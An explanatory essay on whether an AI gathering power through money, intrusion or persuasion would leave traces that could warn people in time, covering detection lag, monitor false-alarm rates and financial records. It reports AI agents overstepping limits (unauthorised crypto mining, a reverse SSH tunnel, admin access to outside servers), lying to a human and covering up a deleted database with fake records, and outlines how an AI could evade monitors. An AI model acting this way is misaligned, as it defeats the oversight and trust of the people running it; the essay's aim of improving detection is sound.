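# Evidence trails left by financial, cyber and persuasion routes to AI power

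## The three routes and the claim that AI power-seeking shows early

A misaligned AI has goals that its developers did not intend, or that people would not want it to have. The mismatch can be harmless. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. Safety researchers worry about misaligned systems that gather money, computing hardware, access or influence without permission, until people can no longer correct them or switch them off.

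### Why an AI might seek power

The usual argument is that an agent will probably do better at whatever it is trying to do if it has more resources and nobody switches it off halfway. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. A few intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Training can also make an agent seek resources by accident. Researchers once trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and in a new setting with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

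Thorstad, who cites that experiment, doubts that any of this would lead to a catastrophe. He argues that even if power would help with many goals, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, and it is harder still to show that they would do so until humanity permanently lost control. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. As part of his support for this, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. However, a model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do with tools and access to a server.

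Other experts also disagree about the risk. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 report describes loss of control as a possibility if systems become able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, and records widely varying views on how likely this is. Given this disagreement, a single incident in which an agent takes computing power without permission shows only that AI agents sometimes pursue resources, not that they would do so to the point of taking over.

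### What each route would provide

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six capacities that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, includes three that draw resources directly from the rest of the world: earning money, hacking and manipulating people. An AI could pursue the others (self-improvement, strategy and technology research) largely in private.

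Money is the most general of these resources, since it buys servers, labour and services from people who need not know who the customer is. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, imagines AI systems earning it through research and financial trading, then renting hardware through human allies or by posing as an ordinary customer. A small real case involves ROME, an agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team was training and that *Let It Flow* (2025) describes. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that ROME tried, without being told to, to mine cryptocurrency, which means running calculations that a digital currency's network rewards with coins. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, it used processors that the team had set aside for training,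 which raised the team's costs.

Intrusion means getting into computer systems without permission. It can give an AI processing power, passwords, data and stolen money, and it can also let an AI out of a closed environment where its developers keep it. *Deviant Machines* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to several server clusters at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

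Persuasion covers everything from swaying a whole public to talking one employee into granting access. It gives an AI things that software lacks, such as hands and a legal identity. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tasked the model with getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) recounts that the model hired a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, and the worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

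An AI could also combine the routes. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI inside a laboratory that obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate, then uses stolen credentials to copy itself to outside servers. It pays for more servers with cryptocurrency, which it first earns by reporting software flaws for bounties. Each conversion point, a step where one resource is turned into another, such as money into computing power, involves someone new who might notice. In this scenario, those parties are a bounty programme and a cloud provider.

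### How visible takeover is in the best-known accounts

Bostrom's book contains the classic story of an AI gaining power without anyone seeing it coming. *Superintelligence 8* describes the story's four phases. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that helps to improve itself. Second, the AI becomes the main force in its own improvement, and its abilities grow rapidly. In the third phase, covert preparation, it works out how to reach its distant goals, acts friendly towards the people around it and, where necessary, escapes their control. It acts openly only in the fourth phase, overt implementation, when Bostrom supposes it is strong enough to need no secrecy.

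The evidence an AI leaves depends on the order of those phases. Bostrom assumes that the AI becomes superintelligent before it starts gathering resources, so it is skilled at hiding from the beginning. Bollinger and colleagues allow for a clumsier start. They write that early power-seeking "may leave obvious traces", whereas a more capable agent may learn to pace its activity and find legitimate-looking cover. Roman Yampolskiy argues instead, in IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, that an AI does not age and so could spend years collecting resources and subtle influence before any open move. People would then have plenty of time to look for evidence but very little to find.

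Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that there would probably be some warning signs of an AI takeover, but that seeing them might not be enough to stop it. Civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, yet people start fighting quickly once they see a chance to coordinate and win. In his default scenario, companies run enormous numbers of AI systems because it is profitable. He estimates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. In this scenario, the systems mostly behave well, and people keep using them despite occasionally catching one stealing or lying.

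In that scenario, an accumulation of power is hard to spot because people hand over most of the power themselves, and the growth of the AI population is the growth of an industry. If people instead kept human-level AI scarce, Karnofsky thinks a single system could still break into some servers, recruit a few allies and start earning money. From outside, this might look like a group of humans renting machines for a trading business. This is quiet accumulation, which means gaining resources in ways that look ordinary or raise no alarm.

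These are all thought experiments, and their authors could choose how visible to make the AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, are more hopeful about detection. They expect loss of control to emerge gradually, and they argue that detecting it early would let people intervene. Their method comes from Cold War military intelligence. It distinguishes an indicator, which is something to watch for, from an indication, which is documented evidence that it is happening. One of their seven indicators is unauthorised resource acquisition, which they expect to show up as unusual calls to software services, unexpected network connections, odd permission requests or attempts to move data out. These signs would all appear in computer records, but they also count recruiting people through manipulation as resource acquisition.

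### Traces, trails and warnings

A trace is any record, physical change or memory that an action leaves behind. An evidence trail is a set of linked traces from which someone could reconstruct what happened and who did it. Attribution means establishing who, or which AI system, was behind an action. A trace becomes a warning only when someone who can act on it reads and understands it while action still helps.

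ROME's developers went through most of this sequence. The first traces were security alerts, which the team took for a conventional incident, The Block reports, perhaps a misconfigured firewall rule or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was calling tools and executing code. In one episode, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection that starts inside a protected network and gives an outside machine a way in past the firewall.

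The detection lag is the time between the first violation and someone recognising it as one. It ended because one team held both sets of records and thought to compare them. This would be much harder with an AI that had left its developer's systems. Bollinger and colleagues point out that investigators can at first trace an AI's lineage to the laboratory that built and trained it. That connection fades as the AI acquires its own infrastructure.

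### The claim, taken apart

The thesis under test is that an AI's accumulation of power would be early and observable, and that people would therefore have a chance to stop it. It bundles together three claims:

1. Accumulation starts well before the AI's power is decisive, that is, before people lose the ability to reverse it (early).
2. It leaves traces that someone can read for what they are (observable).
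3. The person who reads them can still do something about it (useful).

Let T be the time from the first acquisition to decisive power, D the detection lag, and R the time a response takes. The first claim is that T is long, and the second is that D is finite. The third requires that D + R be less than T and that the response work. If D exceeds T, detection comes too late, however long T is. A short T is survivable if detection and response are almost instant, as when a bank's software immediately freezes a payment.

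So one part of the claim can hold while another fails. An internal OpenAI team observed problem behaviour in late May 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, but this early evidence was not useful because, according to *Deviant Machines*, escalation led to no adequate response.

Bollinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that is early but not observable, in which a defence ministry uses an AI to manage military supplies. Over six months, the system shifts supply chains in ways that nobody intended. The decisions are easy to attribute because everybody knows which system is making them. Records exist throughout, but the system's justifications satisfy its overseers, and no one can tell whether it is compromised or efficient. Nobody recognises the pattern until fighting breaks out and forward positions run short, and by then the dependencies are too deep to unwind quickly.

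It is just as possible that AI power-seeking would be observable, but not early. Human intrusion campaigns unfold over weeks or months, while the same authors think an AI could acquire resources in hours. It might leave thousands of legible traces in that time, but an investigator might not see them until the next day. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a warning scale from 0 to 5, on which level 2 describes isolated incidents in systems already in use and level 5 describes harm at scale with corrective measures that no longer work. Evidence would be plentiful at level 5, but it would have been more useful at level 2.

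### A first guess about the three trails

The financial route seems the easiest to trace. Payments leave entries in ledgers, and the other party to each transaction keeps a separate record, so an AI that falsified its own books would still risk exposure from other people's. Growing large might also expose it, while staying small enough to escape notice would slow its growth. In the comments under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader feared that an AI trading inside an ordinary hedge fund might be impossible to stop before it was too late. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets permanently before it let a single actor dominate them.

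An intrusion leaves traces in logs, the records a computer system automatically keeps of its activity. Logs can be precise to the second, but they are often stored on the machine under attack, where an intruder with enough access can delete or alter them. AI systems have already tampered with evidence in a cruder way. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a coding assistant deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions, then created more than 4,000 fake user records that masked the loss. It also falsely told its operator that the old data could not be restored. People eventually found out, but the false answer delayed the recovery.

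Persuasion seems the hardest route to trace. The evidence is scattered across private messages, public posts and people's memories, and no institution records when people change their minds. The TaskRabbit worker, for example, had received a written lie from an AI but had no particular reason to show it to anyone.

On this first guess, money leaves the best evidence trail, persuasion the worst, and intrusion falls somewhere between. That ordering can be tested against the history of fraud, hacking and influence campaigns, and against the AI incidents of 2026. Bollinger and colleagues' ratings of twelve kinds of trace for outside monitors already give some reason to doubt it. They gave top marks for both feasibility and value to conversations with AI systems that users had shared in public. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had collected more than 183,000 such transcripts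 and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, all between October 2025 and March 2026. Unexpected connections between computer systems, the classic sign of an intrusion, rated low on feasibility for anyone without a regulator's access to the data.

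## What turns a trace into a warning

An AI's resource-gathering serves as a warning only if several steps succeed. The act must leave a trace, a person or machine must record it, and the record must survive. Someone with access to the record must read it and recognise that an AI is gathering power. That person, or someone they tell, must then work out which AI is responsible and act in time to help. ROME's developers completed most of these steps within a single team. More often, different organisations handle different steps, and a failure at almost any of them means the warning is lost.

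### Leaving, recording and keeping a trace

Almost anything an AI does leaves some trace, because running it takes processors and electricity, and reaching the outside world takes a network connection. How much an outsider could notice depends on where the AI runs. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four arrangements. A company can run an agent in its own cloud account or buy a product with an agent built in. A hybrid agent works on a local machine but sends its reasoning to a model in a provider's data centre, so every step produces a connection to a known address. The fourth kind runs a downloaded model entirely on its operator's hardware, so it makes no such connections and leaves almost no trace visible from outside.

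Sometimes a trace is missing because someone chose not to keep it. Some model providers let business customers switch off logging of the model's inputs and outputs, and will delete stored records on request. There are good reasons for this, since the logs contain private data. But Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that collecting less data also gives investigators less evidence for reconstructing an incident.

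Records also disappear when systems routinely delete old logs. It is unclear how much evidence this destroys. The technical papers that Bollinger's team reviewed describe which traces agents can produce, but not what share survives or for how long.

### Who is allowed to look

The same team sorts traces into three tiers by the access an investigator would need:

- **Open:** anyone with ordinary research tools can find these traces, which include activity in public code repositories and entries in AI incident databases.
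- **Semi-open:** an observer needs access to a platform or part of a network, for example to notice that an account never sleeps.
- **Closed:** these are internal logs and records of activity on the machine itself, which take insider access, legal powers or physical presence to obtain.

The closed tier has the most detailed evidence and the fewest people able to see it.

This scheme comes from a study that Bollinger and colleagues published through Arcadia Impact in June 2026. They drew on existing literature and 14 anonymous interviews with specialists in security, open-source investigation and AI safety, and rated twelve observable traces for feasibility and value. Feasibility means how reliably an outside analyst could detect the trace today, allowing for an AI's attempts to hide it. Value means how much the trace would reveal if someone saw it.

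| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour | High | High |
| Work far more thorough than the task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial aim | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run advanced models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
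| Unexpected outside connections, or copies appearing on other machines | Low (high with a regulator's access) | High |
| Purchasing records, budgets and filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Public code activity, leaked keys and unsanctioned AI tools | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Security weaknesses of AI suppliers | Medium | Medium |
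| Recurring habits in how agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium |
| Oddly non-human sequences of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low |

Feasibility mostly concerns the steps in the chain up to reading a trace, and value concerns recognising it. Only two of the twelve rate highly on both. The third row illustrates the gap. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called watching this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today", because advanced models need large clusters of processors and only a few companies run them. But ordinary developers send traffic to the same addresses all day, so a connection shows only that somebody is using AI.

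The ratings are working judgements from a small team that spent twelve weeks on the project alongside other jobs. Nobody had tested them against a real case, because the team knew of no confirmed one. The ratings for behaviour rest on only three of the interviews, and one of those experts said he was not fully equipped to judge because he had never experienced an attack by a rogue AI. The last row is rated medium for feasibility here but low elsewhere in the same study. The table is more useful as a list of places to look than as a measure of what would be found there.

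Even people with closed access see only part of the evidence. A company that buys a product with a built-in agent can see its own activity, but only the vendor can compare activity across all its customers. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every possible sign of harm.

The law does not yet require companies to disclose much about such incidents. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, judges in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the July 2026 intrusion probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the relevant California, Illinois and New York laws. Even for incidents above those thresholds, companies need to file little more than a summary. What outsiders learned about the intrusion therefore depended on what the companies volunteered.

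### Reading and recognising

A complete, accessible record is no use if nobody reads it in time. In a project involving Princeton University and the UK AI Security Institute, researchers asked an agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent invented a phone number instead of asking for the real one. The evidence was in the logs, but nobody noticed it until the researchers went through them afterwards, according to Bollinger and colleagues.

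Security teams also get far more alerts than they have time to investigate. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security alerts, experienced human analysts working under pressure typically catch 85–90% of the real attacks among their alerts and correctly dismiss 70–80% of the false alarms. The AI agent in the test caught 97.1% and dismissed 73.4%. This supports the argument by Bollinger's team that a workable monitoring system would need AI to do the first pass and people to judge whatever it flags.

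Automated monitors also miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of them. People are good at noticing when a service they rely on stops working, but an AI that quietly rents a few servers may give nobody a reason to complain.

Recognising a warning is harder still, because the same behaviour can have an innocent cause. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unauthorised AI agents on company computers, paired an agent with a "behavioural twin", an ordinary program that ran the same script with the same pattern of connections. Rules based only on behaviour either flagged both or missed both. The detector that told them apart checked whether the program had both connected to an AI provider's address and opened a command shell. This check would miss an agent whose model ran at an unfamiliar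 address. It also shows only that an agent is present, and most agents are doing what their users asked.

Experts interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues suggested some ways to tell a rogue AI from a human intruder. One was to look for excessive thoroughness, since a person covering their tracks might disguise a single function in a program, whereas an AI with plenty of time and patience might disguise the whole codebase. They also favoured anomaly detection, which means learning what normal activity looks like and flagging departures from it. But another interviewee, a security engineer, said of years of attempts to automate this that "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written descriptions of known threats had worked better.

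Those descriptions require known cases, but according to one interviewee, security teams do not currently track whether an attack involved AI, because knowing would not help them stop it.

### Attributing and acting

Bollinger and colleagues argue that investigators of a possible rogue AI first have to ask what they are looking at, whereas investigators of ordinary intrusions ask who did it. It could be a misaligned system, an AI that a person has hijacked, normal software in unusual conditions, or a publicity stunt. A stunt is a real possibility, since later analysis of one social network built for AI agents suggested that people were running or directing a significant share of the accounts.

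Developers could help by making their models' work traceable. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of eleven AI companies and found that only two, Microsoft's and NVIDIA's, explicitly provide for attributing a model's outputs after release. The companies may do more in private.

Some responses don't need attribution. A cloud provider can suspend an account for breaking its rules without knowing whether the customer is human. But if the provider never learns that an AI was using the account, it has no reason to warn other providers or search for copies of the AI, and the AI loses only that account.

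Finally, someone has to be responsible for responding. Bollinger's team notes that no existing arrangement commits any government or company to investigate reports people file in public incident databases.

### The odds for one act and for many

Some made-up numbers show how quickly these losses add up. Suppose that every act leaves a trace, and that each later step has the following chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded: 0.95 for recording it, 0.9 for keeping it, 0.2 for someone reading it, 0.3 for recognising it and 0.5 for acting in time. (Reading here includes having access, and acting includes whatever attribution the response needs.) The chance p that a single act leads to a useful response is then

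p = 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.026, or about 2.6%.

About 97 acts in 100 go unanswered, even though none of the individual numbers looks hopeless. Improving a weak step also helps far more than improving a strong one. Perfect recording would raise the share of acts that get a response to only 2.7%, while doubling the share of records that someone reads would double the response rate to 5.1%. If the real numbers were anything like these, more logging would achieve little without more reading.

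Fortunately for the people watching, an AI would probably need many acts to gain much power, and they need to catch only one. If the acts are independent, the chance of at least one useful response over n acts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each act has a 2.6% chance of leading to a warning, the chance of at least one warning passes one half at about 27 acts and reaches about 73% at 50. The best argument for expecting a warning is that many acts together can produce one even though each act alone rarely does.

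The 73% chance of a useful response over 50 acts depends heavily on the acts being independent. Suppose the 0.3 for recognition is the chance that anyone knows what to look for at all. If nobody does, they will miss the fiftieth act for the same reason they missed the first. Under this assumption, the chance of a useful response falls to about 30%, and more acts cannot raise it further. If the 0.2 for reading is likewise the chance that anyone ever opens that particular log, the ceiling is 6%.

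*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports a mild version of this problem in a test of a detector that flags individual actions by AI agents that may be leaking information. If each action had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, about 69% of episodes would have contained at least one flag. The actual figure was 59%, because flags tended to cluster in the same episodes. These agents were not trying to avoid the detector, but an AI that had found a blind spot could keep all its activity inside it.

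### The cost of false alarms

More sensitive monitoring would be more likely to catch each act, but it would also produce more false alarms. In another invented case, rogue AIs control 10 of the million accounts at a cloud provider. A detector that catches 90% of rogue accounts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones would produce about 9 true alerts and 10,000 false ones. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take one analyst roughly a year.

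The analysts would make mistakes too. At the human success rates in *SIR-Bench*, they would keep about 8 of the true alerts and 2,000 to 3,000 of the false ones.

Real detectors have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined one that did well on the usual measure: given one hijacked run and one other run, it ranked the hijacked one as more suspicious about 88% of the time. But when 2% of runs were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were attacks, which is still a hundred times the rate of the ten accounts in a million, only about one alert in 250 would be real.

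Some published results look much better because the tests contain so many rogue agents. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of how well monitors catch rogue agents, about 60% of the best detector's alerts were correct, compared with about 9% for a weak one. But 8.1% of the cases in that test were rogue. If only ten accounts in a million were rogue, and the detection and error rates stayed the same, about one in 5,900 of the best detector's alerts would be correct.

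The most promising way to reduce false alerts is to search a smaller group. If all ten rogue accounts were among the 10,000 customers renting the most processors, the hypothetical detector would produce 9 true alerts and only 100 false ones, which an analyst could check in a few days. A conversion point, such as renting processors with newly earned money, could help define that group. But an AI could avoid the group by renting only a few processors through each of many accounts.

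### How much an AI gains before anyone responds

Whether a warning comes early depends on how fast the AI is growing as well as on the calendar. Let L be the detection lag (D in the earlier inequality) and d the time the AI takes to double its resources. If growth is steady, its resources multiply during the lag by

2^(L/d).

After a 12-month lag, an AI whose resources double every month has 4,096 (2¹²) times what it started with, while one whose resources double every year has only twice as much. With the same delay, investigators discover a nuisance in the slower case but may discover something they can no longer control in the faster one.

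The formula also gives T, the time until the AI's power becomes decisive. If decisive power takes K times the starting resources, T is d × log₂K, where d is the doubling time. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which means ten months at monthly doubling and ten years at yearly doubling. A 12-month lag would be too long in the first case but would leave about nine years to respond in the second.

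Time spent on reporting and responding counts in the same way. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act gives companies 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. California allows 15 days for critical safety incidents, or 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In 15 days, an AI that doubles monthly would grow by about 40%, and one that doubles daily would grow nearly 33,000-fold.

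Nobody knows what d would be for a real AI, and steady doubling is only a convenient assumption. Growth could stall when the AI runs out of processors to rent, or jump after one successful intrusion. Growth may also expose the AI. If each extra unit of resources took one act, growing from 1 unit to 32 would take 31 acts. At the earlier 2.6% chance per act, and assuming the chances are independent, there is a 55% chance that at least one act leads to a useful response. Growing more slowly would not lower that chance. The AI would do better with acts that each bring in a lot, or acts that all fall into the same blind spot.

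### Deciding when the evidence is enough

Even with good evidence, officials need a way to decide when to intervene. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues designed the framework they published in February 2026 for this purpose, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on it. The framework combines confirmed findings into a single warning level, whereas Bollinger's team rates individual traces by how easily outsiders could find them.

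Its indicators are unauthorised resource acquisition, scheming, deception, manipulation, self-preservation, drift away from intended behaviour, and goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing a wrong goal that happened to produce good results in training. The world is at level 1 if findings appear only in research, level 2 if there are isolated real-world incidents, level 3 if there are consistent patterns across different deployments, and level 4 if there are widespread incidents with measurable harm.

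The February report did not assign a current level. After OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed incidents that summer, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed those incidents at level 2. Another reader could have chosen a higher level. The criteria for level 3 include two or more indicators in the same system, and those for level 4 include three or more in a single case, with strategic concealment and measurable harm. The February report had already found three indicators in the coding assistant that deleted a company's database and covered it up. The wording doesn't make clear whether a case must meet all of a level's criteria or only some, so two governments could read the same evidence and disagree about whether to act.

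The levels also depend on what people have found. Level 0 means that nobody has observed any indications, which would also be true if nobody had looked. An AI that gathered resources without attracting attention would not change the level.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control could come about in ways nobody has thought to watch for, that AI systems can act faster than people can respond, and that by level 4 the dangerous systems may already be in use at scale. Moving from level 2 to level 3 can mean waiting for more incidents to confirm a pattern. Waiting guards against false alarms, but if an AI were doubling its resources every month, it would have eight times the resources after a three-month wait.

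## Money: records, the people who hold them and what they miss

The early steps in turning a trace into a warning work best for money, because the law requires banks to record payments, keep the records for years and search them for signs of crime. Most failures come later, when someone has to pick one payment out of billions and understand what it is for.

### Following one payment

Suppose an AI sells programming work through a small US company, and a client pays the company $6,000 by bank transfer. The first trace predates the payment, because somebody had to pass an identity check to open the account. The bank collects a name, date of birth, address and identification number and compares them with documents. For a company account, it generally also asks who controls the company and who owns 25% or more of it.

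Criminals already use AI against this step. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the part of the US Treasury that collects banks' reports about their customers. Its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists a November 2024 alert about fraudsters who target financial institutions with deepfakes, which are computer-made faces, voices or documents.

The transfer creates an entry at the company's bank and a matching one at the client's. US banks must keep records like these for five years. The client, or counterparty, separately holds an invoice, a contract and some emails. If an AI broke into the company's bank and deleted the entry, the other bank's copy would survive, and the mismatch would be new evidence.

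Monitoring software then compares the payment with a set of rules and with the customer's past behaviour. A bank expects a technology firm to pay a programming company $6,000, so it will probably hold a complete record of the payment that nobody reads. If something looks odd, such as money that arrives and leaves within the hour, the software alerts an analyst, who decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. A US bank has 30 days to file after it spots the suspicious facts, or 60 if it cannot name a suspect, and it must not tell the customer.

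Suspicious activity reports go into a database that investigators can search, as do the reports that banks file automatically on cash transactions above $10,000. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports. An AI has little use for cash, so the cash reports would probably contain nothing about it.

Other records describe the owner of a business and its assets. A company register gives a firm's name and address and, in some countries, the people behind it. Britain's register names anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes. Tax agencies can learn of the same payment from both parties, because the client will want to deduct the $6,000 as a cost and the AI's company is supposed to declare it as income. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a US-listed company's voting shares generally has to disclose it within days,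 and investment managers with at least $100 million in US-listed shares report their holdings every quarter. These shareholding reports cover only large investors, so they would not reveal an AI until it had become one.

### A name for the account

In most of the world, an AI cannot legally own money, sign a contract or hold shares, though that could change. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (soniafpearson) notes that President Milei of Argentina proposed in 2026 to let AI agents own and manage their own corporations, while legislators in a handful of US states introduced bills that would bar AI from legal personhood. For now, an AI needs a person, a company or cryptocurrency to use money.

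The simplest solution is to hire a person. The same essay argues that an agent able to pay someone to buy it hardware could also pay someone to open an account, and that this person would then serve as a legal and financial shield. Hiring a helper also leaves investigators a good deal more evidence. The bank has the helper's face and address on file, and the helper has messages from whoever hired them and can be questioned. But the helper may believe the employer is human and just an odd client who never wanted to meet, in which case even a full confession would not reveal that the client was an AI.

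Through a company, the AI can sign contracts, send invoices and hire people without a person's name on each transaction. Somebody has to register the company, and it needs a tax number and usually an annual filing, each of which creates a dated record. A chain of companies, each owning the next, creates more records but also spreads them across countries whose investigators have to ask one another for help. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN received 1,131 requests for information from its foreign counterparts and sent out 539 of its own, both small numbers compared with 4.8 million reports.

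Any program can create a cryptocurrency wallet and start receiving payments without identifying itself. Axios describes cryptocurrency as a way into the economy for AI agents, which can use it to set up businesses and exchange funds. But an agent that keeps its wealth outside the legal system can't readily buy property, enforce a contract or leave its money safely with an intermediary, as soniafpearson points out. Even a currency that AIs invented for themselves would be worth only what it could be exchanged for, because the people who sell the processors, hardware and energy an AI needs want human money. Most of an AI's wealth would therefore eventually have to pass through a conversion point where someone could ask for a name. A small purchase might reveal little, since some sellers accept cryptocurrency and ask very few questions.

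### Public ledgers and the Bybit theft

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers store and update together, with no bank in charge. On public blockchains such as Bitcoin and Ethereum, anyone can read the sending address, receiving address, amount and time of every transaction since the system began. The entries are permanent in practice, because changing one would require overpowering the rest of the network.

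The addresses are pseudonyms, long strings of characters that anyone can create in unlimited numbers. To spend from an address, its holder signs the transaction with a secret key, and other computers check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone had the key, without revealing who.

Investigators link addresses by looking at how money moves between them. On Bitcoin, for example, several addresses that pay into a single transaction usually have the same owner. Investigators follow the money until it reaches an exchange, a business that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money and in most countries has to check its customers' identities. They can then use a court order or police request to get the name behind the address. Thieves try to break the trail with mixers, which pool many people's coins and pay them out again, and with bridges, which move value from one blockchain to another.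 Some currencies, such as Monero, hide the addresses and amounts from outsiders.

The largest test of this kind of tracing began on 21 February 2025, when hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that malicious code directed the money to hidden addresses, and that staff realised something was wrong only after the transfer. The signatures were valid because Bybit's own people had approved the transfer, believing it was routine.

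Attribution took only hours. At 19:09 UTC the same day, the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT submitted evidence that the thieves were the Lazarus Group, a name for North Korean state hackers. Arkham's *Bybit $1 Billion Hack Bounty Solved by ZachXBT* (2025) describes the submission as an analysis of test transactions and connected wallets the thieves had used before the attack, along with their timing. Five days after the theft, the FBI named the same culprit in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), published about fifty addresses and asked exchanges to block money coming from them.

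By then, the thieves had converted some of the assets and dispersed them across thousands of addresses on several blockchains. In August 2026, almost eighteen months later, Bybit (2026) reported that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that exchanges and custodians had frozen another $30.5 million, together about 5% of what it lost. It had also sued North Korea and obtained a court order freezing stolen assets it had identified. The suit names the people holding or moving those assets as "John Doe" defendants because nobody knows who they are.

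The detection lag D in the earlier inequality was less than a day, and the response still failed. The speed of attribution is also less encouraging for the AI case than it looks, because investigators had years of records of Lazarus thefts and could recognise familiar wallets and habits. An AI stealing for the first time would have no such history, so the ledger might show the theft just as clearly without revealing who did it.

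Blockchain records don't expire as server logs do, so if investigators ever connected a single address to an AI, they could read every payment that address had made or received, including those from years when nobody was looking. The records are reliable evidence of who authorised those payments only if signatures are hard to forge. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement in December that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, so the statement doesn't show that anyone can forge the signatures on a blockchain or a bank record, but some signatures now in use may have become weaker proof of who authorised a payment.

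### How often records lead to discovery

Researchers usually can't measure what share of wrongdoing people detect, because they can't tell how much people miss. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, got around this problem by using the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies when the fraud at its client Enron came to light in late 2001. Its other clients then had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short-sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) looked for similar fraud among them.

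The economists counted only misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the new scrutiny could expose it but could not have deterred it. Let f be the share of companies committing fraud, c the chance that someone exposes a fraud in normal conditions, and a the chance under this extra scrutiny. If fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and everyone else's, the rates of exposed fraud in the two groups are f × a and f × c. Dividing the ordinary rate by the Andersen rate gives

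(f × c) / (f × a) = c / a.

The unknown f cancels out. Because the probability a cannot exceed 1, c cannot exceed c / a. If fraud was found at 2% of ordinary companies and 6% of former Andersen clients, the normal chance of detection, c, would be at most one third. It would be one third if the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, and one sixth if it exposed half of them.

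The best estimate of the detection rate from the real data was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. Estimates varied with the definition of misconduct, from 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors had detected to 0.52 for cases in which the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had taken accounting enforcement action. Dyck and colleagues combined detection rates with exposed cases to estimate that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

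The method fails if Andersen's clients were more prone to fraud than other companies, because c / a would then be too low. The economists cite earlier comparisons that found no such difference. They note that Andersen was convicted of obstructing justice, not of bad auditing, and that the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. The new auditors, anxious to distance themselves from Andersen, may also have objected to accounts that others would have let pass. The frauds are only alleged, because companies nearly always settle before a court rules on intent.

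Even so, a detection rate of around a third weakens the case that accumulation would be observable. These were large listed companies with audited accounts and thousands of shareholders, and a small private company serving an AI would have far fewer people checking on it. But corporate fraud means misleading people about a business, and an AI with real customers might not need to falsify its accounts. The comparison is better evidence of how much watchers miss than of how likely they would be to catch an AI.

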